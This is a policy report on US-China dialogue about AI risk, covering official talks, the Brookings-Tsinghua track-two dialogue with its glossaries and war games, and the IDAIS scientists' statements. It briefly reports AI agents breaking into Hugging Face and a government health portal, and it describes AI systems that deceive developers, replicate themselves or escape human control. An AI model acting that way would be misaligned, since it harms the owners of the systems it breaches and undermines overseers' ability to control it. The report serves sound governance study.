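# US-China dialogue on AI risk: official talks, unofficial channels and multilateral forums

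## What the two countries discuss, and through which kinds of channel

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and people from both countries have met to discuss its dangers since 2019. As of early December 2026, the two governments have an official dialogue on the subject. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to it in Beijing in May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, and gave it a name and a timetable in Washington in September. In Washington they also agreed on an incident channel, through which either government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. Neither government has published rules for the channel. It was not yet running in mid-November, and senior officials were contacting each other directly instead, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply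 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Unofficial meetings also continue. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, spoke of several "very substantive" discussions in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer.

The two governments use different names for the official dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The news site ChinaTechNews quotes both readouts, the governments' own published accounts of a meeting, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two sides' readouts often differ. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the American term, as the news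 agency AFP noted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese readout uses "AI".

### Who is in the room

Diplomats classify such meetings by whom the participants represent. In track one, officials represent their governments. The new dialogue, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most visible American participant, is track one. So are the exchanges on AI during the two sides' trade consultations in September, which China Daily covered in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Only track one can commit a state, because an official can promise a notification, name the agency that will take calls and order a ministry to change a rule.

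Official talks are also the easiest to break off. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues, as the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Joe Biden and Xi announced a government channel on AI in November 2023, which prompted Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Officials met in May 2024, and that August a Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), pointed to a second round. No second round followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts more than two years without an official conversation. Such gaps are common, but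 Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the two countries' standing talks on maritime military safety and argue that a dialogue can last if it meets regularly, keeps a narrow scope and is of practical use to both.

Track two consists of unofficial talks between experts, scientists or former officials who cannot commit their governments. One example is the dialogue on AI and national security between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says such talks let people explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Participants also have time, which serving officials rarely have. Sacks adds that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus.

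Some of these groups agree on a text. In one from October 2025, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published, American and Chinese experts recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", but neither government is obliged to act on that statement.

It is harder to establish whether track two talks change what governments do. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in track two talks, told KPBS that this "was only possible" because of years of quiet discussion. He may be right, but he is judging a process he belonged to, and there is no way to test whether the two leaders would have agreed without it.

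Track 1.5 lies between the two and consists of unofficial talks that serving officials attend in a personal capacity. Officials can hear the other side's reasoning first-hand and try out ideas, but their government can disown anything they say, and their promises bind nobody until they repeat them in track one. The nearest well-described case concerns military communications, not AI. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, says that her side floated ideas in unofficial meetings for restoring the military contacts that China had cut in 2022, then negotiated them through formal channels. KPBS presents this as track two, but whether officials attended or experts carried the ideas for them, a government was using unofficial meetings to test its own proposals, which is the purpose of track 1.5. Beran's account is also stronger evidence than Shanahan's on the general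 point, because she worked inside the government that took up the ideas.

Official and unofficial talks depend on each other for a reason particular to AI, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Much of the knowledge about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is in companies and universities, while the authority to handle a national crisis is in government. Diplomats may not know what to ask without help from engineers, who have no power to order anyone to answer.

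### The risks on the agenda

AFP's preview of the November talks listed infrastructure hacking, bioweapons, AI agents that run out of control, military use and mass surveillance. Most of these fall into four categories of risk, which call for different remedies.

**Accidents and loss of control.** An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks online by itself, can cause harm that nobody intended and its developer did not foresee. VOA recounts two cases. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian case shows why a purely national response falls short. The government under attack can see the intrusion, but the logs, the developer and the power to compel the developer are in another country. Help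 may also come from abroad. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident.

**Misuse by non-state actors.** Criminals or terrorists could use AI to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that small groups or even individuals could acquire capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. According to Quartz, Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to such actors. Neither state can prevent such misuse alone, because an attacker will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Safeguards on every American model would achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model would help someone develop a pathogen, and vice versa. Xiao regards this as the most promising area for early cooperation.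 It doesn't require either government to concede anything about its own conduct.

**Military escalation.** Armed forces use AI to sift intelligence and recommend action faster than human staff can. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that China's army has sought an advantage by acting faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A state that slows its decisions to keep people in charge may fear losing to one that does not, so restraint is risky for a state that practises it alone. This reasoning underlies the nuclear commitment of 2024 and a broader understanding that Bessent described on 20 November 2026. He said that Trump and Xi want a person to take part whenever either country starts a major military operation,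 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

**Misunderstanding of the other side's intentions.** A harmless or accidental act can still do damage if the other government takes it for a hostile one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if stray agents entered sensitive infrastructure. Xiao says that when governments distrust each other, one may have to choose its response before it can tell a technical failure from an attack. Neither government can solve this through its own precautions alone, because the other government holds the mistaken belief. Bessent has named avoiding misunderstandings as an aim of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*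 (2026).

The two sides can also misunderstand safety proposals. Kimmel notes that Beijing may see an American offer to limit frontier AI as a covert way to contain China's rise. He also warns that Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners, so two delegations could endorse the phrase but mean different things by it.

One event could involve several of these risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the affected country's government believes the attack was deliberate and retaliates, the accident becomes a military matter within hours. Xiao would also put AI's effects on children, jobs and education on the agenda. She thinks these are the least politically sensitive risks, and they are also the ones each country can come closest to managing alone.

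### Why these two states

Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, calls the United States and China the two dominant actors in AI, though not the only ones. Their dominance makes an understanding between them significant; it would settle little if a dozen countries had equally strong models. The gap between the two in AI capability also affects what each is willing to discuss.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States has an advantage but that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American models. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that Moonshot has published its parameters so anyone can run and alter it.

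Test scores give a rough check on these impressions. The company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gave the leading American model 58 points in late September 2026. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported a comparison, cited by Xiaomi itself, in which Kimi K3 had 44 points and the best Chinese open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had 46.3. Because the leading open-weight models were Chinese, the difference of about 12 points reflects both the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones and the lag of China behind the United States. It is better treated as an upper limit on the national gap, since a Chinese company could have a stronger model that it has not opened. Index points do not convert into months, and an average over many tests does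 not measure how well a model would attack a power grid. The figures are also more than two months old, and the top score had risen by five points in September alone.

The open-weight lag is roughly the time governments have to prepare for the misuse of a dangerous model. An American company can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw a model of similar ability once a developer anywhere has published its weights. Chinese companies' decisions about publication strongly affect how long the lag is.

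The gap may be larger in hardware. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips, but he was defending American export limits at the time and offered no measurement. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. But the lead may also make Beijing wary of accepting limits. Kimmel compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing to reach parity first rather than negotiate controls "from 'behind'".

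### Talks between two powers and forums for many

A multilateral forum is a body or conference open to many states, such as the UN General Assembly, the international AI summits or the G20 group of large economies. Talks between Washington and Beijing could contribute to the work of such forums. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a global conversation about AI requires the two countries to lay the foundation for everyone else. For instance, if they had already agreed on what counts as a serious incident, a larger conference could start from that definition and avoid a dispute between its two most powerful members. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* likewise holds that many of the subjects it recommends for bilateral talks could also be discussed at the AI summits. Multilateral forums can also bring the two governments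 together before bilateral talks. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety* reported that before their September talks, both governments signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a G20 text, and their science officials met on the margins of a G20 ministerial.

But it is just as conceivable that two governments that settle matters privately will have less reason to work through forums where other countries can object, and that everyone else will then receive finished rules. At a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, Edelman found that countries with fewer resources already feel they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI". He still expects US-China talks to stay at the forefront, because he thinks international organisations will struggle even more than national governments to keep pace with the technology. Bilateral and multilateral diplomacy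 will soon overlap again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump has said Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

The table includes the 2024 nuclear commitment, made that November according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, and the 2026 Shenzhen summit, described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

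| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their track-two dialogue on AI and national security | Brookings |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi announce a government channel for consultation on AI | Brookings |
| May 2024 | Officials hold the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Xiao |
| August 2024 | A Chinese press release points to a second round | Geopolitechs |
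| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Centrum.cz |
| October 2025 | US and Chinese experts agree on a text about the digital economy and AI | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI | Xinhua |
| September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade consultations | China Daily |
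| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel | *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* |
| 15 November 2026 | The United States announces an AI supply-chain declaration with nine partners | VOA |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; the Chinese readout promises more cooperation on AI | The Straits Times |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent reports the leaders' understanding on military AI | The Straits Times |
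| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami (scheduled) | AiF |

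## How a track-two dialogue works: Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security

In July 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. Afterwards, people from the Brookings Institution asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutes could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian told this story at a public event in January 2025, whose transcript is Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The institutes had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

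Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue while at Brookings, had two reasons for wanting it. By 2018, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, but the two sides had very little contact on the subject. Two-country talks also seemed to him the more productive place to begin, because he believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had formed between two powers first and reached other countries later.

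### Conveners, funders and participants

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, have funded the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Minderoo's founder, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, wants armies to use AI to spare civilians, a goal he sums up as "no harm to citizens". Brookings says it remains independent of its donors.

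Colin Kahl, who was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, leads the American team. Hass and Edelman have also served in government. Others are specialists, such as Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Xiao describes a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who do not all attend every round but meet among themselves between rounds.

Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 members of the Chinese working group on definitions. Two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese army, and two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University. The rest come from CISS and civilian universities. The four with military ties bring the dialogue close to track 1.5, because Santoro (2022), who has organised US-China nuclear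 dialogues, counts military officers among the officials who make a meeting track 1.5.

### What happens in and around a round

The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. They held the ninth round in Munich in February 2024 and the twelfth there a year later. One reason for using a neutral venue is to protect the participants. In her September 2026 article, Xiao writes that researchers need places where they can disagree without fearing that attendance will make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

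The institutes published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, which Meserole says took pressure off the conversation. He considers dinners and side conversations just as important, because the acquaintances people made at the early meetings helped sustain the dialogue during the online rounds.

Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos on agreed topics and sent them to the other. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful, for a strategic reason. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't know how easily a military AI system can go wrong, they will expect China to deploy such systems quickly, and some will argue that the United States must cut its own safety testing to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about Americans. A memo in which the other side's experts accurately describe the failures weakens that argument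 but can't remove it, because those experts don't decide how fast their military deploys AI.

Both sides contribute to the agenda. In Munich in 2025 they put forward 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They have also taken turns writing the crisis scenarios. Schneider says the choice of scenario is informative because each team tends to write about what it fears most.

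### Two sets of definitions

Early on, the participants found that without shared definitions they could not be sure what the other side meant. Xiao says they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The Brookings and CISS teams each wrote their own glossary instead, although China Daily describes the result as a single "shared glossary". The American team released its first set of terms in August 2024 and added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) states in its introduction that none of the definitions is official.

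The exercise was worth doing because the two teams defined terms differently, as their entries on autonomous weapons show. The American team took its definition from a Pentagon directive, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese team used a working paper that China had submitted to UN talks in 2022, which divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without any human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways humans cannot predict.

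A drone that searches for radar stations and attacks them by itself, but that its operator can recall, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is not an "unacceptable" one under the Chinese definition, because someone can stop it. The Chinese wording seems to require a weapon to have all five features to count as unacceptable, and few armies would want a weapon they could neither stop nor predict. If both governments promised to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in this sense, they would give up almost nothing, but an American who had not read the definition might think they had given up a great deal.

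The two teams also differ over "meaningful human control". The American entry sets three conditions: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they have proper training and a weapon designed and tested for effective control. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is "not an official military term" and understands it to mean that a person confirms the action at critical points, such as when the system verifies a target and again before it strikes.

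The American definition concerns what the person knows, while the Chinese definition concerns when the person steps in. An officer who approves three prompts in ten seconds without knowing what the sensors have found would satisfy the Chinese definition and fail the American one. A well-informed commander who launches a thoroughly tested weapon and lets it choose among targets in a defined area might do the reverse. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, has since described the first problem in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which members of both delegations wrote. He observes that the person nominally in control often gives only formal approval, with little chance to intervene.

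A third case is "loss of control", which in the American glossary means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or replicates itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law in the Chinese group, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he wrote one in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), drawing partly on an official Chinese safety framework. His core definition is close to the American one, but he also includes loss of control over *knowledge*, as when terrorists use a model to learn how to make biological or chemical weapons. Americans would usually call that misuse, since the model is doing what its user asks. If the two governments agreed to warn each other about any "loss of control", a Chinese official might expect to hear about such a terrorist group, while an American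 official might not think to send a warning.

Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, says the terminology work gave the two sides something to discuss when more substantive talks had become difficult. She attributes the differences to each country's technological tradition and security culture. Those may have contributed, but some differences arose because each team relied heavily on its own government's documents, which were written for different purposes. The Pentagon needed a category for approving weapons, while Chinese diplomats needed a position on what a treaty should ban.

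### Simulated crises and proposals on nuclear command

The games began as short hypothetical cases. Schneider says even the first attempt included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, and the participants were able to discuss it. Later cases covered the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons and AI-generated disinformation. She wrote her scenarios so that no one could tell which country had caused the accident. When the groups met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

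Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who works on cybersecurity, had the impression that nobody wanted events to get out of hand and that almost everyone wanted a person to stay in control. He also concluded that AI could give commanders better information faster but add uncertainties that lead to escalation. His first impression is weak evidence of how governments would behave, because the players were on mixed teams, dealing with an accident that neither country intended, and had no territory to defend and no superior demanding a response. Schneider uses the games to find dangers that both countries share and points at which they misread each other, without claiming that the games predict anything.

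Another track-two series on military AI has used a harsher scenario, a role-play described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). An algorithm fails, and one imaginary country's weapon hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot. The participants soon agreed that if the two militaries were hostile, nobody would believe that an algorithm was to blame. A former US official in the group says the exercise persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles. The group then worked on standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents, including how one country could trust the other to keep a faulty system out of service until it was repaired.

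The Brookings and CISS participants have tried to organise such cases into a general model. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, an AI-enabled platform then acts, the action does damage, and the injured state responds, possibly with AI-enabled weapons that can fail in turn. Governments can't prepare for every such crisis, so they need a way to rank them. The usual method multiplies an event's probability by its seriousness, but Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. She suggests governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. Sun would also begin with those systems, but would monitor less mature ones in case they advance suddenly.

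Kahl explains why any such ranking would be hard to turn into a treaty. The same software can run on civilian and military networks, and a drone with AI looks much like one without it. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets. He therefore proposes eight measures to start with, most of which would need little or no inspection. For example, the two militaries could exchange their testing procedures without exchanging code, notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, or require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime.

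One of his proposals would extend the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. Each country would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The 2024 commitment covers only how each country makes its own decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who keeps full control of that decision can still act on a false warning if an adversary's AI has corrupted the data.

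In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and says that both sides should also consider AI's benefits. He would break the process of deploying and using nuclear weapons into steps, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both sides can accept. He would also extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons and have track-two talks begin working out which ones.

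### How results reach the two governments

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who ran unofficial workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, thought such meetings should change how participants think and transfer that change into politics. He saw that these aims conflict, because people close to power are better placed to influence policy but less free to consider new ideas in the room.

In Edelman's account of the Brookings dialogue, deniability lets participants speak freely, and they have time for what he calls "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", which officials rely on others to produce. He compares the arrangement to the UN expert group on cybersecurity in which he took part, where specialists tried to reach a common understanding and governments then adopted as much of it as they liked. He says track two may have better ideas than official diplomacy, but doesn't claim it has better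 access. Hass adds that progress is "very jagged". Several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a good deal, so it is difficult to judge such a dialogue by any single round.

On the American side, the talks reach government mainly through former officials. Participants in the talks in Thailand met Pentagon staff beforehand to discuss their plans and arranged to report back afterwards. One of them said former officials also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Participants in the Brookings dialogue have been less specific in public, though Kahl would have known whom to call while the Biden administration was in office. But many of his political colleagues left government in January 2025, and a new administration may have little interest in advice from its predecessor's officials.

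Outsiders know much less about how reports of the talks reach the Chinese government. The same participant in the Thailand talks could only "hope" that his Chinese counterparts briefed their government. He also assumed that someone at every meeting was gathering information on the Americans, and he didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. The army professors in the CISS group and the centre's ties to a former vice foreign minister suggest more regular routes, but they do not show who reads the reports or whether anyone acts on them.

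The two teams also differ in how openly they can disagree with their governments. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, Hass writes that the Biden administration's chip controls failed to hold China back and made it more determined to become self-reliant. He names Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, among those who accepted the mistaken idea of a race. Xiao criticizes Beijing much more mildly, writing in her September 2026 article that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official dialogue, leaving the United States to shape much of it.

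Chinese participants speak more freely about technical questions than about military policy. At the January 2025 event, Lu said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks, and Xiao replied that other Chinese experts strongly disagreed. But when a journalist asked how the two armed forces' approaches to AI differed, nobody spoke at first. Schneider then said that no one there could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies while the group was still waiting for comparable documents from China. The Chinese glossary has a similar reservation under "transparency", where it states that openness about AI systems must not harm national interests.

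The Chinese participants are still useful to talk to. The Express Tribune, carrying a Reuters report on unofficial nuclear talks, notes that people in such meetings can generally speak with authority about their government's position. In those talks, the Chinese side said it was convinced it could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. If Beijing influences what its participants say, such a statement is better evidence of the position Beijing wants Americans to hear, and less likely to be an idea the speaker is trying out. An American participant may learn a good deal about official Chinese thinking from CISS and still not know how far that thinking could change.

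### Did the dialogue lead to the nuclear commitment?

Participants differ in how strongly they link the dialogue to Biden and Xi's agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions. Kahl said in January 2025 that the talks had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of those decisions, and that Biden and Xi later "endorsed this principle". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying that five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the leaders' decision. Forrest credits the glossary. His version is the least likely, because the teams published their definitions less than three months before the leaders met in November 2024, and neither set defined a nuclear term.

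A commentary that Brookings published in spring 2024, before the official talks in Geneva, says the two teams had built a common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the best documentary evidence that the participants agreed on this principle before their presidents, who adopted it in similar words at least six months later.

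But the principle did not need to come from the dialogue, because the United States had already put a similar rule into its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. On the American side, the dialogue could at most have provided some confidence that China would agree. Edelman writes that about five years before his essay, serious defence officials in each capital suspected the other of putting AI on or near the nuclear "button". If Chinese experts told Americans year after year that they opposed this, and Kahl's team passed it on, officials would have had more reason to think the subject worth raising. That contribution is plausible, but Edelman attributes the leaders' statement to both the unofficial dialogue and "quiet and politically risky diplomacy" by governments, and the order of events doesn't show how much each mattered.

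The dialogue's effect in Beijing is even harder to establish. In 2025 Xiao said only that the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts. Sun, writing in 2026, recounts the leaders' agreement without crediting track two and calls unofficial dialogue a "supplementary channel". Their modesty is weak evidence either way, because a scholar at a Chinese university would be unlikely to claim to have shaped a decision by Xi. An account from someone who negotiated the commitment, like Beran's account of the military contacts, would be far better evidence. Unofficial talks also tend to leave incomplete records. Pacific Forum's 2024 review of a track 1.5 nuclear dialogue it helped run relies on meeting reports, some of which remain unpublished.

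Other dialogues give a rough idea of how often this works. An anonymous participant in the Thailand series thinks AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023 if track-two talks had not made officials comfortable with the subject. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that its unofficial talks with Chinese experts on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use led to an invitation for the Americans to a track 1.5 forum in Changsha. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the talks' success. Jiang (2026) describes a failed US-China track-two dialogue on a subject very close to that of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. It drew attention to the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but its points "were not reflected" in either country's policy. Expert agreement is evidently not enough unless governments want to use it, and the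 nuclear commitment may have succeeded because both leaders were promising something they already intended to do.

### The sceptics and the participants' replies

Hass says he heard doubts about track two both inside government and after he left. The simplest doubt is that experts enjoy meeting and will keep doing so whether or not anything results. Edelman answers that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake and that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. The glossaries are a better answer, because negotiators of an agreement on autonomous weapons can use them to spot phrases that seem shared but would cause trouble. After the first official meeting, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) judged from outside the dialogue that the most productive talks on military AI would probably remain unofficial, because those dealt with practical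 work, including terms, case studies and simulated conflicts.

Critics also worry about what the other side learns. Guest and Williams, who favour such talks on managing the risks of advanced AI, warn that they could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are. The participant who was content to have his remarks reported to Chinese intelligence wanted to send those messages, but an engineer explaining how a system fails might give away information by accident. Memos about failure are useful because they are specific, but the same detail makes them riskier to share. Shanahan says he understands the pessimists and goes into every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

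Xiao's reply is that scholars should prepare while governments are not ready to talk. That was a good argument in 2019, when there was no official dialogue on AI, and such preparation helps explain why Americans and Chinese had definitions and scenarios ready when their governments became interested. The argument is less persuasive now that the governments have agreed to talk. By September 2026, Xiao thought that experts were already discussing many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles were political. She has also said that each new round of sanctions makes the unofficial meetings harder to hold, and the participants cannot stop the sanctions.

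## Dialogues among AI scientists and companies, and the institutes that run them

Most participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue work on security policy or military affairs. Researchers who build and study advanced AI have held their own track-two meetings since 2023, and the best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, now at Tsinghua. At each meeting, participants talk for a few days and sign a public statement. IDAIS had held five meetings by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

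| Meeting | Date and venue | Organisers | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registering, auditing and shutting down dangerous models |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency planning and verification |
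| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their developers |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### What the five statements asked for

Nineteen people signed the first statement, whose text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted governments to define red lines and make operators immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. Shutting down every copy is impossible for an open-weight model. The signatories also said leading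 developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Oxford signatories left the red lines undefined, and a larger group defined them in Beijing five months later. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined them, as did people from Chinese industry, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described their attendance as tacit endorsement.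 Officials risk little by expressing enthusiasm in private, so the fact that a state-funded institute hosted the meeting in the capital is better evidence that the government was comfortable with it.

In Venice, the scientists proposed that governments create international bodies to prepare for AI emergencies. They also wanted developers to prove to their own national authorities that a system would not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which carries the text, adds that states could deny market access to developers who ignored global standards. The signatories also called for research on verification, so that countries could check one another's safety claims. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the text, as did Ong Chen Hui, a serving official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Ong's presence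 brought the meeting close to track 1.5.

The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems. The signatories of its statement said some existing systems could already undermine their developers' attempts to control them and were sometimes inclined to do so. They asked for mandatory safety testing, monitoring before and after release, and an international body to coordinate "global verifiable red lines". The Oxford signatories had asked for "sufficient human control" two years earlier, although Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* called the Shanghai statement the first global appeal to keep AI under human control.

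The London participants shifted the emphasis again, from AI systems escaping control to people misusing them. Their statement, printed in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a legal compact defining the levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. Defenders would get early access to such models so they could fix vulnerabilities first. For open-weight models, the scientists suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but acknowledged that this would only slow its spread. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

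The London proposals are easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than the earlier ones. Each government could test models, protect its power grid and screen DNA orders without inspecting anything in the other country. The main exception is a proposal to share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders. The drawback is that loss of control, the subject that brought the group together, gets little more than a warning at the end.

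### Could anyone test the Beijing red lines?

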